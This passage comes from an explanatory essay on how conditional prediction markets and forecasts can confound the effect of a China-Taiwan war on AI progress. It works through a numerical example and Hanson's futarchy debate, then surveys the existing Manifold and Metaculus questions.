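The two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of war and peace, give the correct overall forecast of 46.5%. But they don't measure the effect of a war. The forecast is slightly higher given war, although war makes the milestone less likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. Someone deciding whether to pay for chip factories outside Taiwan needs to know that effect. Keeping the odds of fast and slow progress at 50–50 in both cases gives a 35% chance with war and 50% with peace.

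The size of the distortion depends on how strongly AI progress affects the risk of war. In every row below, war has the same overall chance of 20% and the same average effect of minus 15 points:

| Chance of war, fast AI | Chance of war, slow AI | Milestone given war | Milestone given peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 25% | 15% | 41% | 48% |
| 30% | 10% | 47.5% | 46% |
| 35% | 5% | 54% | 44% |

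In the third row, learning whether a war had happened would move the forecast by only 0.4 points on average. A method that ranks questions by how much their answers would change the forecast would therefore discard the Taiwan question as uninformative.

Experts disagree about which row is closest to reality. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China would have more reason to attack if its leaders feared a permanent American lead in AI, especially while American companies still depend on Taiwan. But they also say that politics will remain the main consideration and that it is debatable whether China's leaders think AGI is near. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that there is a decent chance of a war for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes AGI seriously. As in the first row, such a war would provide little evidence about the speed of AI.

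### Whether conditional markets can avoid the problem

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system in which governments choose policies by comparing conditional market prices. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* objects that these markets estimate probabilities that are not causal, so a government that relied on them could make the wrong choice. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight compares them to observational studies, which can find that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this problem alone is enough to cripple futarchy.

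Bolton Bailey tested one of Dynomight's thought experiments with a real market on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads. The organiser flips only the coin with the higher closing price and refunds bets on the other. A day before the market closes, traders learn which way coin B always lands.

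Coin A was the better choice at the start, but traders bid coin B far above it. They reasoned correctly that if coin B turned out to be all tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. Their bets would stand only if coin B was all heads. The early price therefore reflected how good coin B would be if chosen, rather than how good a choice it was given the information available.

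Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that this price was badly biased but thinks organisers can prevent such bias. It appears when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then makes the decision using that information. Hanson would announce the timing of a decision just beforehand and let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can run again before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. Making some decisions at random also removes the bias, because a random choice carries no information about anything else.

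These remedies suit an organisation that controls its own decisions, but AI forecasters cannot set the timing of a Chinese invasion or randomise whether one happens. Insiders also have good reasons not to trade. China and Taiwan both prohibit betting on prediction markets, and dnoticias.pt reports that American authorities arrested a soldier accused of using confidential information to win $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president.

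Forecasters can still improve the question by asking it separately for fast and slow AI progress, using a measure such as AI revenue in 2028, and comparing war with peace within each case. In the example above, this would recover the drops of 20 and 10 points if the measure captured everything that affected both the war and the milestone. Asking again shortly before a war would also help, because by then people would know how fast AI was moving.

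Another option is to condition the forecast on an event that AI progress cannot influence, such as an earthquake that stops TSMC's factories for a year. A war might change many things besides chip supply, so an earthquake would isolate the effect of lost production much better. But large earthquakes in the right place are rare, so traders would have even less reason to get the price right.

### The questions that exist

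Manifold's market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* comes closest to the question forecasters need answered. It stood at 18% in a copy from December 2025. Only 15 people had traded in it, for a total of 627 units of play money, so one or two confident traders could have set that probability. Manifold's market on an invasion before 2030 had attracted about a thousand traders and 560,000 units.

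The creator of a Manifold question asks whether a war would slow AI more by disrupting chip supply than it would speed AI up through military research. If a war starts, the answer will depend on Metaculus's forecast of when AGI will arrive. If there is no war, Manifold will void the question. The creator is open to changing these rules. One commenter objected that nobody can observe what would have happened without the war.

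Comparing the AGI forecast just before and just after an invasion would be a reasonable substitute only if forecasters already knew how fast AI was moving. In the example with fast and slow worlds, forecasters who didn't know which world they were in would raise their forecast from 46.5% to 47.5% when war broke out. The market could then pay out as if the war had sped up AI.

Other conditional questions ask about quantities rather than dates. Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar* asks how much computing power a dollar will buy ten years after an invasion. Metaculus (2023) asked for the ratio of American to Chinese notable AI systems in 2030, with and without an invasion, and has since closed the pair to new forecasts. That ratio could stay the same even if both countries fell years behind schedule. Metaculus has also run a tournament of conditional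 pairs, announced in *Metaculus launches Conditional Cup*.

Forecasts of AI dates mostly leave Taiwan out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts did not mention a possible conflict, and asks forecasters to say when they exclude such shocks and how likely they think those shocks are. It also asks for new estimates of AI dates if a war happens, since the discussions it found were more than two years old. A small panel paid to spend a few days on the question would probably produce better estimates than a prediction market conditional on war, which will most likely refund every bet.
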